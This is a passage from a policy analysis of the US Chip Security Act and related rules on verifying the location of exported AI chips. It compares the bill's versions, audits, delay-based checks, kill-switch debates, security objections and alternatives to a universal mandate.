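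BIS can visit a foreign buyer before deciding on a licence (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). It chooses which buyers to visit, and between visits, generally nobody has to prove where the chips are. BIS could require such proof as a condition of an individual licence, but this would not cover chips going to countries for which exporters need no licence, such as Japan, the declared destination in the Taiwanese smuggling case.

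### A location condition that BIS didn't enforce

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements to most of the world and created exceptions for trusted companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an authorisation that let companies build data centres in specified locations without further approval, except in countries under a US arms embargo. Operators with one class of data-centre authorisation had to prove that their chips had not moved.

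In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, BIS (2026) published guidance clarifying that the licence requirement based on a buyer's headquarters still applies, because it is older than the rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023. It adds that data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice. The guidance therefore confirmed a limit on who may receive chips, which is different from proving where they are.

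The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to ensure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. The recommendation put no duty on exporters. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Huizenga, Representative Moolenaar said that the Chip Security Act advances the plan "by implementing location verification". Implementing it goes further than the plan, which only called for exploring it.

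### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the Commerce Department's remote-access rule to 16 November. The rule regulates the chips in a data centre, because the data centre's tenants receive no hardware. It covers both new shipments and chips already on site, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

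Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 10,000 GPUs and rents them all to local banks. When the banks' contracts end, it rents most of the GPUs to an AI company from Beijing. The operator may now need a licence, although no chip has moved. To enforce the rule in this case, BIS would need the operator's contracts and evidence of who owns its customers.

The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department require a license for remote access to chips when their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would then no longer have to base its case on a shipment or on how an operator uses its hardware.

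### How the Chip Security Act has changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors, including Moolenaar and Foster. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of that version. Huizenga offered a third version on 28 June as an amendment to the House's defence bill.

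| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Enable reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | As in March |
| Accepted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security, with no examples | The same, with periodic audits and delay-based checks among the examples | The same, with company certifications also listed |
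| How far the duty goes | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" at enactment | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same techniques, as far as the department's own recommendations support them |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information about a move, a new user or tampering | Required when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip | The department may require them |
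| First study of further mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years | Due within two years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | The department must require them | The department may require them | The department may require them |

The most important change is in the first row. The original bill required exporters to outfit each chip with a mechanism that verifies its location. The committee's version instead requires that someone be able to find out whether the chip has gone to a forbidden country, which an inspector can do without the chip sending any message.

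This change came in stages. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, moved the deadline to one year and accepted audits, but it still required mechanisms that "implement location verification". In April 2026, *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) still described the bill as proposing geolocation tracking technologies, which fits the original bill better than the version the committee had just approved.

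### Chips inside and outside the bill

The original bill covers the two main export classes for advanced AI chips and servers, 3A090 and 4A090, and related classes for products that contain such chips. The July 2025 draft let the Commerce Department narrow this to products marketed for AI data centres. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, makes this narrowing compulsory. It excludes anything that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as well as ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. Powerful gaming cards would therefore be exempt, even if a data centre used them in large numbers.

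The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore doesn't cover a GPU that is already in a Malaysian data centre until somebody sells it on or moves it abroad. Huizenga's amendment also makes clear that the department need not apply the requirement to chips inside the United States, which leaves open the gap that the Houston smuggling case exposed.

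No version of the bill makes clear exactly who must run the checks. Each directs the department to require that the chips have a mechanism, but the duty of running the checks might fall to Nvidia, a distributor or the data centre. The June amendment excludes manufacturers such as TSMC that don't design the chips, and directs the department to seek public comment on whom the duty should cover.

### Could a company comply without electronic tracking?

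Under the later versions, a company could comply without electronic tracking if the Commerce Department allowed it. The June amendment lists four kinds of accepted mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another company the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- delay-based verification through a trusted landmark server
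- other methods, or combinations of methods, that the department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are made by people and are unrelated to the signed reports that GPUs produce. As a condition, the department must be satisfied that the company keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A hyperscaler that runs its own data centres has this kind of control. Amazon, for example, could probably comply for its sites in Malaysia with the records it already keeps.

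A Malaysian neocloud might rely on audits instead, but Rehman points out that the department, not the company, decides which method counts. The June amendment lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept a written statement from Amazon, require delay-based checks from a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur, and add surprise inspections for a reseller with no track record.

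The word "periodic" doesn't require audits to be unannounced, and a company that knows the date can bring chips back for the day or prepare dummies. The department could require random visits in its regulations, but under this wording it could also accept one scheduled visit a year.

### What "practicable" leaves to the Commerce Department

Under the March version, the department "shall" require a mechanism that enables reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable". "Shall" means that the department must impose some requirement. The rest of the wording lets it decide how reliable the verification has to be, and when a method would be too difficult or expensive.

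For example, it might find that delay-based checks are practicable in Sydney but not in Hanoi, which is too close to the Chinese border, and accept audits in Hanoi. It might also accept audits for a bank that keeps its GPUs offline. Exempting every neocloud because checks are inconvenient would be harder to defend, since the word "maximum" implies doing as much as is realistic. But the bill doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a number of visits or an acceptable rate of missed diversions, so a weak rule could still meet its terms.

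A second limit is that the techniques must be feasible and appropriate on the day the bill becomes law, so the department couldn't base the first requirement on a method that engineers perfected a year later. The demonstration of delay-based checks on an H100 is evidence that the technique already exists, although a chip company could argue that a rudimentary prototype isn't ready for a million chips.

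Under the June amendment, the requirement would apply only as far as it is consistent with the department's recommendations, instead of "to the maximum extent practicable". The department would have 210 days to recommend a set of mechanisms that are effective, technically feasible and cost-effective and that preserve US technology leadership. If it recommended only audits and company statements, it wouldn't have to require anything electronic.

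Courts would probably do little to change BIS's decision. The amendment applies the administrative procedures of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control law, and that act exempts BIS from most of the judicial review that government agencies ordinarily face. Nvidia would find it hard to sue over a requirement it considered too strict, as would an advocacy group over one it considered too weak. Congress could still hold hearings, withhold money or change the law.

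The department could also waive requirements altogether. Under the June amendment, it would first have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. Slow sales at one company would presumably not be enough. It would also have to find that existing export-control powers have not solved the problem of competing foreign chips that lack such mechanisms, and send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance.

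### Reports and a possible register

Under the original bill, a licence holder has to tell BIS only when it obtains credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to a different user, or has been the target of tampering. The March version instead requires a report if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

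The March version would catch far more chips, because most smuggled ones would stop responding. It would also produce many false alarms, so the length of the "reasonable time" matters. BIS might receive thousands of reports about broken cables if the limit were a week, but six months would give a smuggler plenty of time. The June amendment lets the department decide whether to require these reports.

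The later versions also drop the duty to report a change of user. If a neocloud in Singapore sold its GPUs to a restricted company in the same city, the original bill would require a licence holder that learned of the sale to report it. The later clause covers only diversion to a destination of concern, so the GPUs could pass the check. Other export rules might still make the sale illegal.

All three versions would allow the department to keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, but none would require it. The May 2025 bill would let the department demand information for this record from licence holders. The June amendment would extend this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips, which would include server makers. Investigators lacked such a record for the GB300 rack in Shanghai.

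Breaking the new rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. Wilful violations carry criminal penalties of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Kill switches, geofencing and Foster's licensing bill

In May 2025, before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The original bill took up tracking, but on the second idea it called only for the department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The department would also study workload verification, or ways to check what kind of computing a chip is doing. The June amendment names neither of these study topics, although the department could still study any other method it considered appropriate.

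The July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment both contain a clause under which nothing in the bill directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting a device to working in a certain area). A separate clause in the June amendment applies the same limit to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The department could thus require new firmware for delay-based checks, but the bill wouldn't oblige it to require stronger physical protection around a GPU's secret key.

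The clause on kill switches only prevents the bill from being read as an order to install them, and doesn't ban them. The June amendment also preserves the department's other enforcement powers. If existing law already allowed the department to require geofencing, the clause wouldn't obviously take that power away. Nvidia could also install a kill switch voluntarily, though it opposes them.

Foster plans to return to the second idea in 2027 by proposing a licence check inside the chip. An authority could issue a signed digital licence for a particular chip, valid for perhaps 90 days, and the firmware would check the signature and date each time the chip started. Under the Chip Security Act, a smuggled GPU that never responds to a landmark could still train AI models in Shenzhen. A GPU that needed a valid licence would stop working when the licence ran out, unless somebody broke the protection.

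The kill-switch clause leaves this kind of function out of the Chip Security Act, so Foster would need a new law or an amendment to the Act. The function would also carry the same risk as a chip that stops working until it passes a location check, since a failed renewal could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

### Rules in other countries

Other governments can regulate the movement of chips too. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. This gives officials a chance to stop a shipment at the border, but it doesn't let them keep checking where the chips are. It also depends on an honest declaration, which the exporter of the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 didn't make.

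Foreign laws that protect privacy or require companies to keep certain data inside the country could complicate US checks. The June amendment requires the department to explain how its regulations would work in such countries and to be flexible where necessary. For example, the department could use a local verifier that sends BIS only the result.

### Where the bill stands

After the committee vote in March 2026, supporters looked for a way to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. A July report republished by the Office of Sen. Banks said that the bill would go into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict exports of the best chips to China, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

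The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already included all three, and that the administration had discussed them with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Kasanmascheff is more cautious, describing the chip export ban as part of a proposed Senate amendment as of 23 November and saying that the defence bill the House had passed contained nothing comparable.

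The last obstacle in the negotiations was removed on 3 December. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the three bills, as House and Senate leaders already had. Her anonymous sources said that the bills had changed little and that negotiators might release the full package that week. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, but this was likely because Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

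The text is not out yet, so it is unclear which version of the Chip Security Act the negotiators used. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which fits the later versions. That is less than Senator Warren, who supports the bill, promised that day. She said that any chip leaving the United States should be "tagged" to show which country it goes to.

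If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the timetable in Huizenga's amendment, the department would have to send Congress its recommendations by July 2027 and propose regulations by September. The requirement itself would be due by December 2027, and the first study of improved mechanisms by December 2028. The department would then have up to two more years to require any of those mechanisms, so exporters might not have to use them until the end of 2030.

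## Should tracking of sold chips be compulsory?

Even if the Chip Security Act passed, the Commerce Department would still decide whether exporters face an occasional audit or frequent electronic checks. There is a good case for requiring some kind of check on every large export, but the case for electronic checks on every exported chip is weaker for now because nobody has tried them on a large scale. A law that let an outside party switch chips off would be much harder to defend.

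The bill has supporters in both parties. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported AI chips won't reach the Chinese military. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker of the House in January, has promised to work for the Senate's chip provisions, according to The Korea Times.

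Some participants in this debate have money at stake. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, ASF and GeoComply expect location verification to be the main way to comply with the bill, and GeoComply sells location services. Chipmakers, which mostly oppose the bill, earn money on every chip they sell, including the ones smugglers buy. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund quotes White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

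### Smugglers won't volunteer

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) calls for location checks to become standard practice. The obvious reason to make them compulsory is that smugglers won't join a voluntary scheme. But smugglers can also defeat a compulsory scheme by taking their chips offline, so compulsion may seem to make no difference.

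*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga) replies that a chip taken offline at least stops confirming that it is in an allowed place, so BIS knows where to look. How much this helps depends on how many honest owners report. In the earlier example of a million chips, with 30,000 smuggled and every owner taking part, about half of the unresponsive chips were smuggled. If tracking is voluntary and only 40 percent of the honest owners' chips are enrolled, nearly 600,000 honest chips don't respond either, and only about one unresponsive chip in 20 is smuggled.

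So making tracking compulsory helps mainly by getting honest owners to report. Reporting would burden them, and BIS would gain little if their chips often failed the checks for innocent reasons.

A mandate would also protect any seller that wants to track its chips from losing customers to rivals that don't. If only Nvidia requires tracking, a customer who dislikes it can buy from AMD. A law covering both companies would remove that reason to switch.

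A mandate would deliver less than some supporters expect, because whoever is running smuggled chips in Shenzhen has no reason to install a firmware update that reveals their location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that such an update could in principle locate GPUs that Nvidia has already exported, and this might work for honest owners.

### Too few inspectors

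Few people in this debate think BIS has enough staff to find smuggled chips by visiting data centres. Burga calls the agency chronically underfunded and understaffed. Supporters of compulsory tracking conclude that the checking has to be automatic, with companies doing most of it.

Opponents can reply that location alerts also need staff to act on them. AI Frontiers concedes that BIS may struggle to act on location data without more people and money. The Megaspeed case supports this, since officials already had reason to suspect the company but took 17 months after their visit to blacklist it.

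Electronic checks would make each inspection more useful, which is why CSET recommends combining them with a small number of visits. But if Congress passed the mandate without paying for anyone to follow up, BIS would mostly get a longer list of suspected cases. A mandate that exporters could meet with audits alone would save even less labour, because people have to do the audits.

### More chips for partly trusted countries

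The CAIS Action Fund argues that the United States must now either restrict exports to every country where smugglers operate, which pushes honest buyers there towards other suppliers, or sell freely and accept the smuggling. It says location checks would let the United States sell more chips to these countries with less risk. AI Frontiers makes the same argument about "swing states", which have good relations with both the United States and China.

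This reasoning is sound, but the bill doesn't guarantee anyone more chips. BIS would have to relax its licence requirements separately, and it most recently extended them to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Congress is also handling the bill together with the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

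A universal mandate could weaken buyers' incentive to cooperate with tracking. If every buyer has to accept tracking, an honest neocloud in Kuala Lumpur gains no advantage over its competitors by doing so. The company benefits only if BIS uses the results to approve more exports, either to Malaysia as a whole or to companies with a good record.

### Would a location check make chips less secure?

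Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that has long opposed backdoors in encryption, sets out the security objection to the 2025 version of the bill. American and allied governments, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure use the same chips that Nvidia exports. Attackers who found a flaw in the location function might use it to locate sensitive systems, or to break in and disrupt the chips. The flaw could remain in old chips after their maker stopped supporting them.

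The CAIS Action Fund replies that modern GPUs can already prove their identity and state to a remote party. It argues that a delay-based check would extend this function through a software update, so it would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. The strength of this reply depends on what the check adds to the existing system.

In the simplest design, a landmark server times how long the GPU takes to return a signed report, which it can already produce. The GPU runs no new code, so the check can't introduce a new flaw inside it. But the server that holds the GPU needs a program to pass messages to and from the internet, and the owner has to let those messages through the firewall. The verifier also needs a database of results. All of these can have flaws, and an attacker who took over the program might reach other parts of that server.

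Engineers can limit this risk. The program could open every connection itself, so that the owner wouldn't have to accept incoming ones. It could send only a fixed-length number, run with few privileges, and have public source code that customers could inspect. Cloud companies already run monitoring programs that do more than this one would, so adding it would create little risk for them. The added risk would be greater for a bank whose GPUs currently exchange no messages with the outside world, which is a good reason to let banks choose audits instead.

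Location checks near China's borders may need the GPU to sign faster, because slow signing makes them too imprecise there. Faster signing would probably require new firmware. Firmware has deep access to the chip, and a mistake in the code that reads the landmark's request could let an attacker copy the secret key or interfere with the GPU. The attacker would normally have to break into the server first. Nvidia also updates its firmware for other reasons, and each update carries some similar risk.

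O'Grady's point about shared hardware matters most here. If Nvidia shipped the same firmware everywhere, an American hospital would have the new code even though the bill need not apply inside the United States. The hospital could choose not to install the messaging program, which would close the route from the internet, but the new code would still be on the chip.

A separate channel that the owner can't control, such as a radio link from each chip to the manufacturer, would be far more dangerous. Its messages could get past the owner's firewall, and the owner couldn't inspect them or cut them off. Delay-based checks don't need such a link, and the later versions of the bill don't direct the department to require one. O'Grady also expects the mechanism to need extra components and power. A radio might need them, but sending a few short messages a day would not.

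The CAIS Action Fund's reply therefore works well for checks that reuse attestation as it is, and less well for those that need new firmware. Both kinds of check would still create a new record of where chips are, which attackers would want. The department could reduce the risk by having independent researchers examine the code before requiring it, and by making companies fix flaws for as long as owners have to run it.

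### The comparison with the Clipper Chip

O'Grady compares the bill's mechanism to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt calls and data. The chip attached a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, to each conversation. The government held a copy of each chip's key, and officials could use that key with the field to decrypt the conversation. Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its case against kill switches and built-in controls.

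In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, revealed a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. A user could attach a fake field that the receiving chip would accept. The checksum protecting the field was only 16 bits long, so a computer could find a fake that passed by trying about 65,000 possibilities. O'Grady describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is not what Blaze showed. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

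The CAIS Action Fund answers the comparison with the Clipper chip by pointing out that a delay-based check can't read anyone's data. This is the most important difference, because someone who stole Clipper keys could listen to private conversations, while someone who hacked a landmark would learn which chips had responded and roughly where they were. The Fund also says the check needs no new hardware, which is true of this method but might not be true of mechanisms the department requires later.

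The CAIS Action Fund's claim that the process would be transparent and under the owner's control is less convincing. Nvidia's GPU firmware isn't public, and an owner who switched off a compulsory check could get into trouble. To support the claim, the Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software features controlled by the user are not hardware backdoors. The quotation omits the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional", which would not describe a compulsory check.

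The Clipper Chip is therefore a useful comparison for the risk of forgery, but not for the risk to customers' data. A chip in Shenzhen that could fake a reply from Singapore would be worse than one that didn't respond, because BIS would stop looking for it. The Clipper Chip is also a warning about trust, because the government never forced private companies to use it and few wanted a chip with a function that served the government rather than its owner.

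### Requirements that nobody has tested

The chip industry's best-known objection is the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). John Neuffer, the association's chief executive, said on 3 March that it couldn't support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that complex and costly requirements could undermine trust in American chips. The association's members, including Nvidia, would have to build and pay for these mechanisms.

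Just over three weeks later, the House committee approved a version of the bill that allows audits. Audits are not new and do not take place on the chip, so the objection now applies mainly to the electronic option. It still matters because the department could require delay-based checks from some companies.

The claim that tracking sold chips is infeasible is hard to defend. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of generalist software engineers built the H100 prototype in a few weeks from readily available software. Nvidia has acknowledged that it is technically feasible to develop software that reports location. Its new Fleet Intelligence requirement shows that it thinks it can make customers install a program, but does not show that the program can measure a chip's location.

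It is still fair to call the tracking of sold chips "untested", because a prototype that works for the engineers who built it hasn't been tested against a smuggler with a dark-fibre line, or in thousands of data centres with badly configured firewalls. The CAIS Action Fund calls the demand for proof at a global scale a catch-22, because the trade associations oppose deployment and then object that the technology hasn't been deployed.

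The department could get around this problem by starting with a small trial. It might run delay-based checks on 20,000 chips in five countries, publish the number of false alarms, and pay a team to try to cheat the checks. Exporters outside the trial could use audits in the meantime. Burga thinks a blanket requirement would be reasonable for delay-based checks, because the chips already have the necessary functions, but could backfire for features that still need years of research.

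### Would buyers turn to Chinese suppliers?

Former congressman Todd Tiahrt, writing in Townhall, compares the chip bills to a law he voted for in 1998. Congress had heard that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, so it put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the US rules. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law.

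The satellite rules made it hard to buy American parts at all, while a location check lets the sale go ahead. The rules are therefore more like the existing licence requirements for AI chips than like tracking. Tiahrt has a stronger argument when he warns that officials can't easily change a rule that Congress has written into law. The bill's waiver and the department's freedom to choose methods would give officials some flexibility, but neither would let the department drop the requirement just because sales were slow.

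Tiahrt also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But the US and Chinese governments both limit Nvidia's sales in China, so this growth is very weak evidence that a company in Indonesia would choose Huawei to avoid a location check.

CSIS gives a more plausible explanation of how tracking could reduce sales. The more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more easily competitors can present their own as trustworthy. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a mandate would make it look as if the US government controlled the technology. If this is right, the same software could deter more buyers when Washington requires it than when Nvidia does. There is too little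 evidence to say how many.

### Smugglers will adapt

Hoefer and O'Grady both doubt that location checks would stop determined smugglers. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that checks needn't be perfect to deter people, especially those planning a large data centre, who would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

This reply holds for smugglers who need a steady supply from the same seller, but not for a shell company that orders once. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad need different rules. CBS News reports that Nvidia supports legislation that would explicitly authorize the Commerce Department's rules on remote access.

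Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware will largely fail to slow China's AI development even without smuggling, because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on having the best chips. If so, even a perfect tracking system would achieve less than its supporters hope. But this is an argument against export controls as a whole, and while the United States keeps them, weak enforcement rewards the companies that break them.

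### From reporting to remote disabling

Opponents fear that a duty to report where chips are would lead to a power to switch them off. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. An attacker who stole the signing key for a kill switch could stop thousands of machines in a data centre at once. A flaw in a location check that only reads data would normally do much less harm.

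The fear has some basis, because several people who support tracking want to go further. Before the bill existed, Representative Foster already wanted chips to need a licence to start up, as Reuters reported, and he still plans to propose this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Burga also wants features that would slow chips down in forbidden places or let someone revoke their licences. O'Grady cites a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which each licence would allow a limited amount of processing before the owner had to renew it.

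The bill does not ban kill switches, although the CAIS Action Fund says that it explicitly forbids them. According to AI Frontiers, some supporters point out that owners can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. Nvidia responds to such comparisons by saying that the user controls those features. It is right to draw this distinction, because a kill switch in an exported chip would let someone else disable a machine against its owner's wishes.

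Tracking would make Foster's licences somewhat easier to introduce, because every chip would already have a registered owner and a routine connection to a verifier. The licences would still need firmware that stops a chip from working without a valid licence, which a location check doesn't require.

The worry is therefore a reasonable prediction about politics. Congress could address it without giving up tracking by replacing the current clause with a ban on requiring any function that disables or slows a chip remotely. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but it would have to do so openly.

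### Four alternatives

None of the alternatives in the table requires every exporter to use the same mechanism.

| Approach | Objections it avoids | Smugglers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Universal mandate for electronic checks | None | Those who move chips before the first check, buy inside the United States, or disappear after one order |
| Voluntary checks | Forced security risks; fear of US government control | Anyone who doesn't sign up |
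| Contract terms set by the seller | A law that is hard to change; part of the fear of government control | Those who buy through a reseller or from a seller without such terms |
| Easier licences for those who verify | Forced use of untested mechanisms | Those who split orders among shell companies to stay below the limits |
| More inspectors and rewards for informants | Weaknesses added to chips; untested technology; remote disabling | Those who move chips between visits and whose colleagues keep quiet |

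Voluntary checks suit owners who already want to monitor their machines, but, as described earlier, they would leave too many honest owners' chips out of the records. They could still be a good way to test the technology.

Contract terms can reach more customers, and Nvidia can change them faster than Congress can change a law. But Nvidia would be policing its own sales. It can relax the terms when business is slow, and it has not always been eager to find diverted chips or accept export limits. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier chip bill. Customers may also see little difference between these terms and a government requirement, since Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence will be used for Commerce Department audits.

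Easier licences would give buyers a reason to ask for tracking. Burga applied this idea to an exception that let a company in a partly restricted country receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He proposed cutting the limit to 200 unless the chips had certified security features. A smuggler who wanted 8,500 chips without those features would then need 43 shell companies instead of five. Setting up a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so the cost wouldn't stop them, but 43 companies would be harder to hide.

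The exception belonged to a system of country tiers that BIS has since abandoned, so the numbers are out of date. The principle could still apply to the five countries that BIS added in November 2026. For example, BIS could approve licences faster for Malaysian companies whose earlier chips have kept passing their checks.

BIS took a similar approach in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. According to Burga, all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise this to customers. But encryption also protects the customer, while a location check mainly benefits the US government, so buyers may need a larger reward to accept one.

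More inspectors would avoid nearly all the technical objections but would cost more per site. Informants could help inspectors choose which sites to visit. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Foundation for American Innovation supports, would give people who report violations anonymously 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects.

Offering whistleblowers a share of the fine might have worked well in the Supermicro case, where compliance staff allegedly had suspicions that their superiors overrode. It would work less well against a shell company with no assets, because the company couldn't pay the fine and the whistleblower would get nothing. It also requires someone who knows about the smuggling and is willing to report it.

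Each alternative misses different smugglers, so it makes sense to combine them. BIS could require audits or company statements for all large exports, add delay-based checks for risky buyers after a trial, and offer faster licences to those who pass. The June version of the bill would allow this combination, which would still be a mandate but would not put the same untested mechanism on every chip.

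### What cloud companies' own practice supports

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes Google as using something similar to the built-in reporting system Foster wanted. Reuters' sources made a weaker claim.

Google's practice is good evidence that a company can keep an accurate inventory of a very large fleet and check machines' identities automatically, so it is harder for a hyperscaler to argue that accounting for its chips is impractical. This evidence supports the bill's least intrusive options, audits and company statements, more than it supports delay-based checks.

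Google's example is little help with the question of consent. Google chose to track its own property, decides who sees the records, and can change the system whenever it likes. Under a mandate, a neocloud would have to share information about its property with a supplier or a foreign government. That may be a fair condition for buying a controlled chip, but Google's choice doesn't show that it is.

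Google's practice is also a poor guide to dealing with owners who resist. Google can send its own staff to look for a missing TPU, but BIS may need permission from a foreign government, and from the company it suspects, before anyone can inspect the site.
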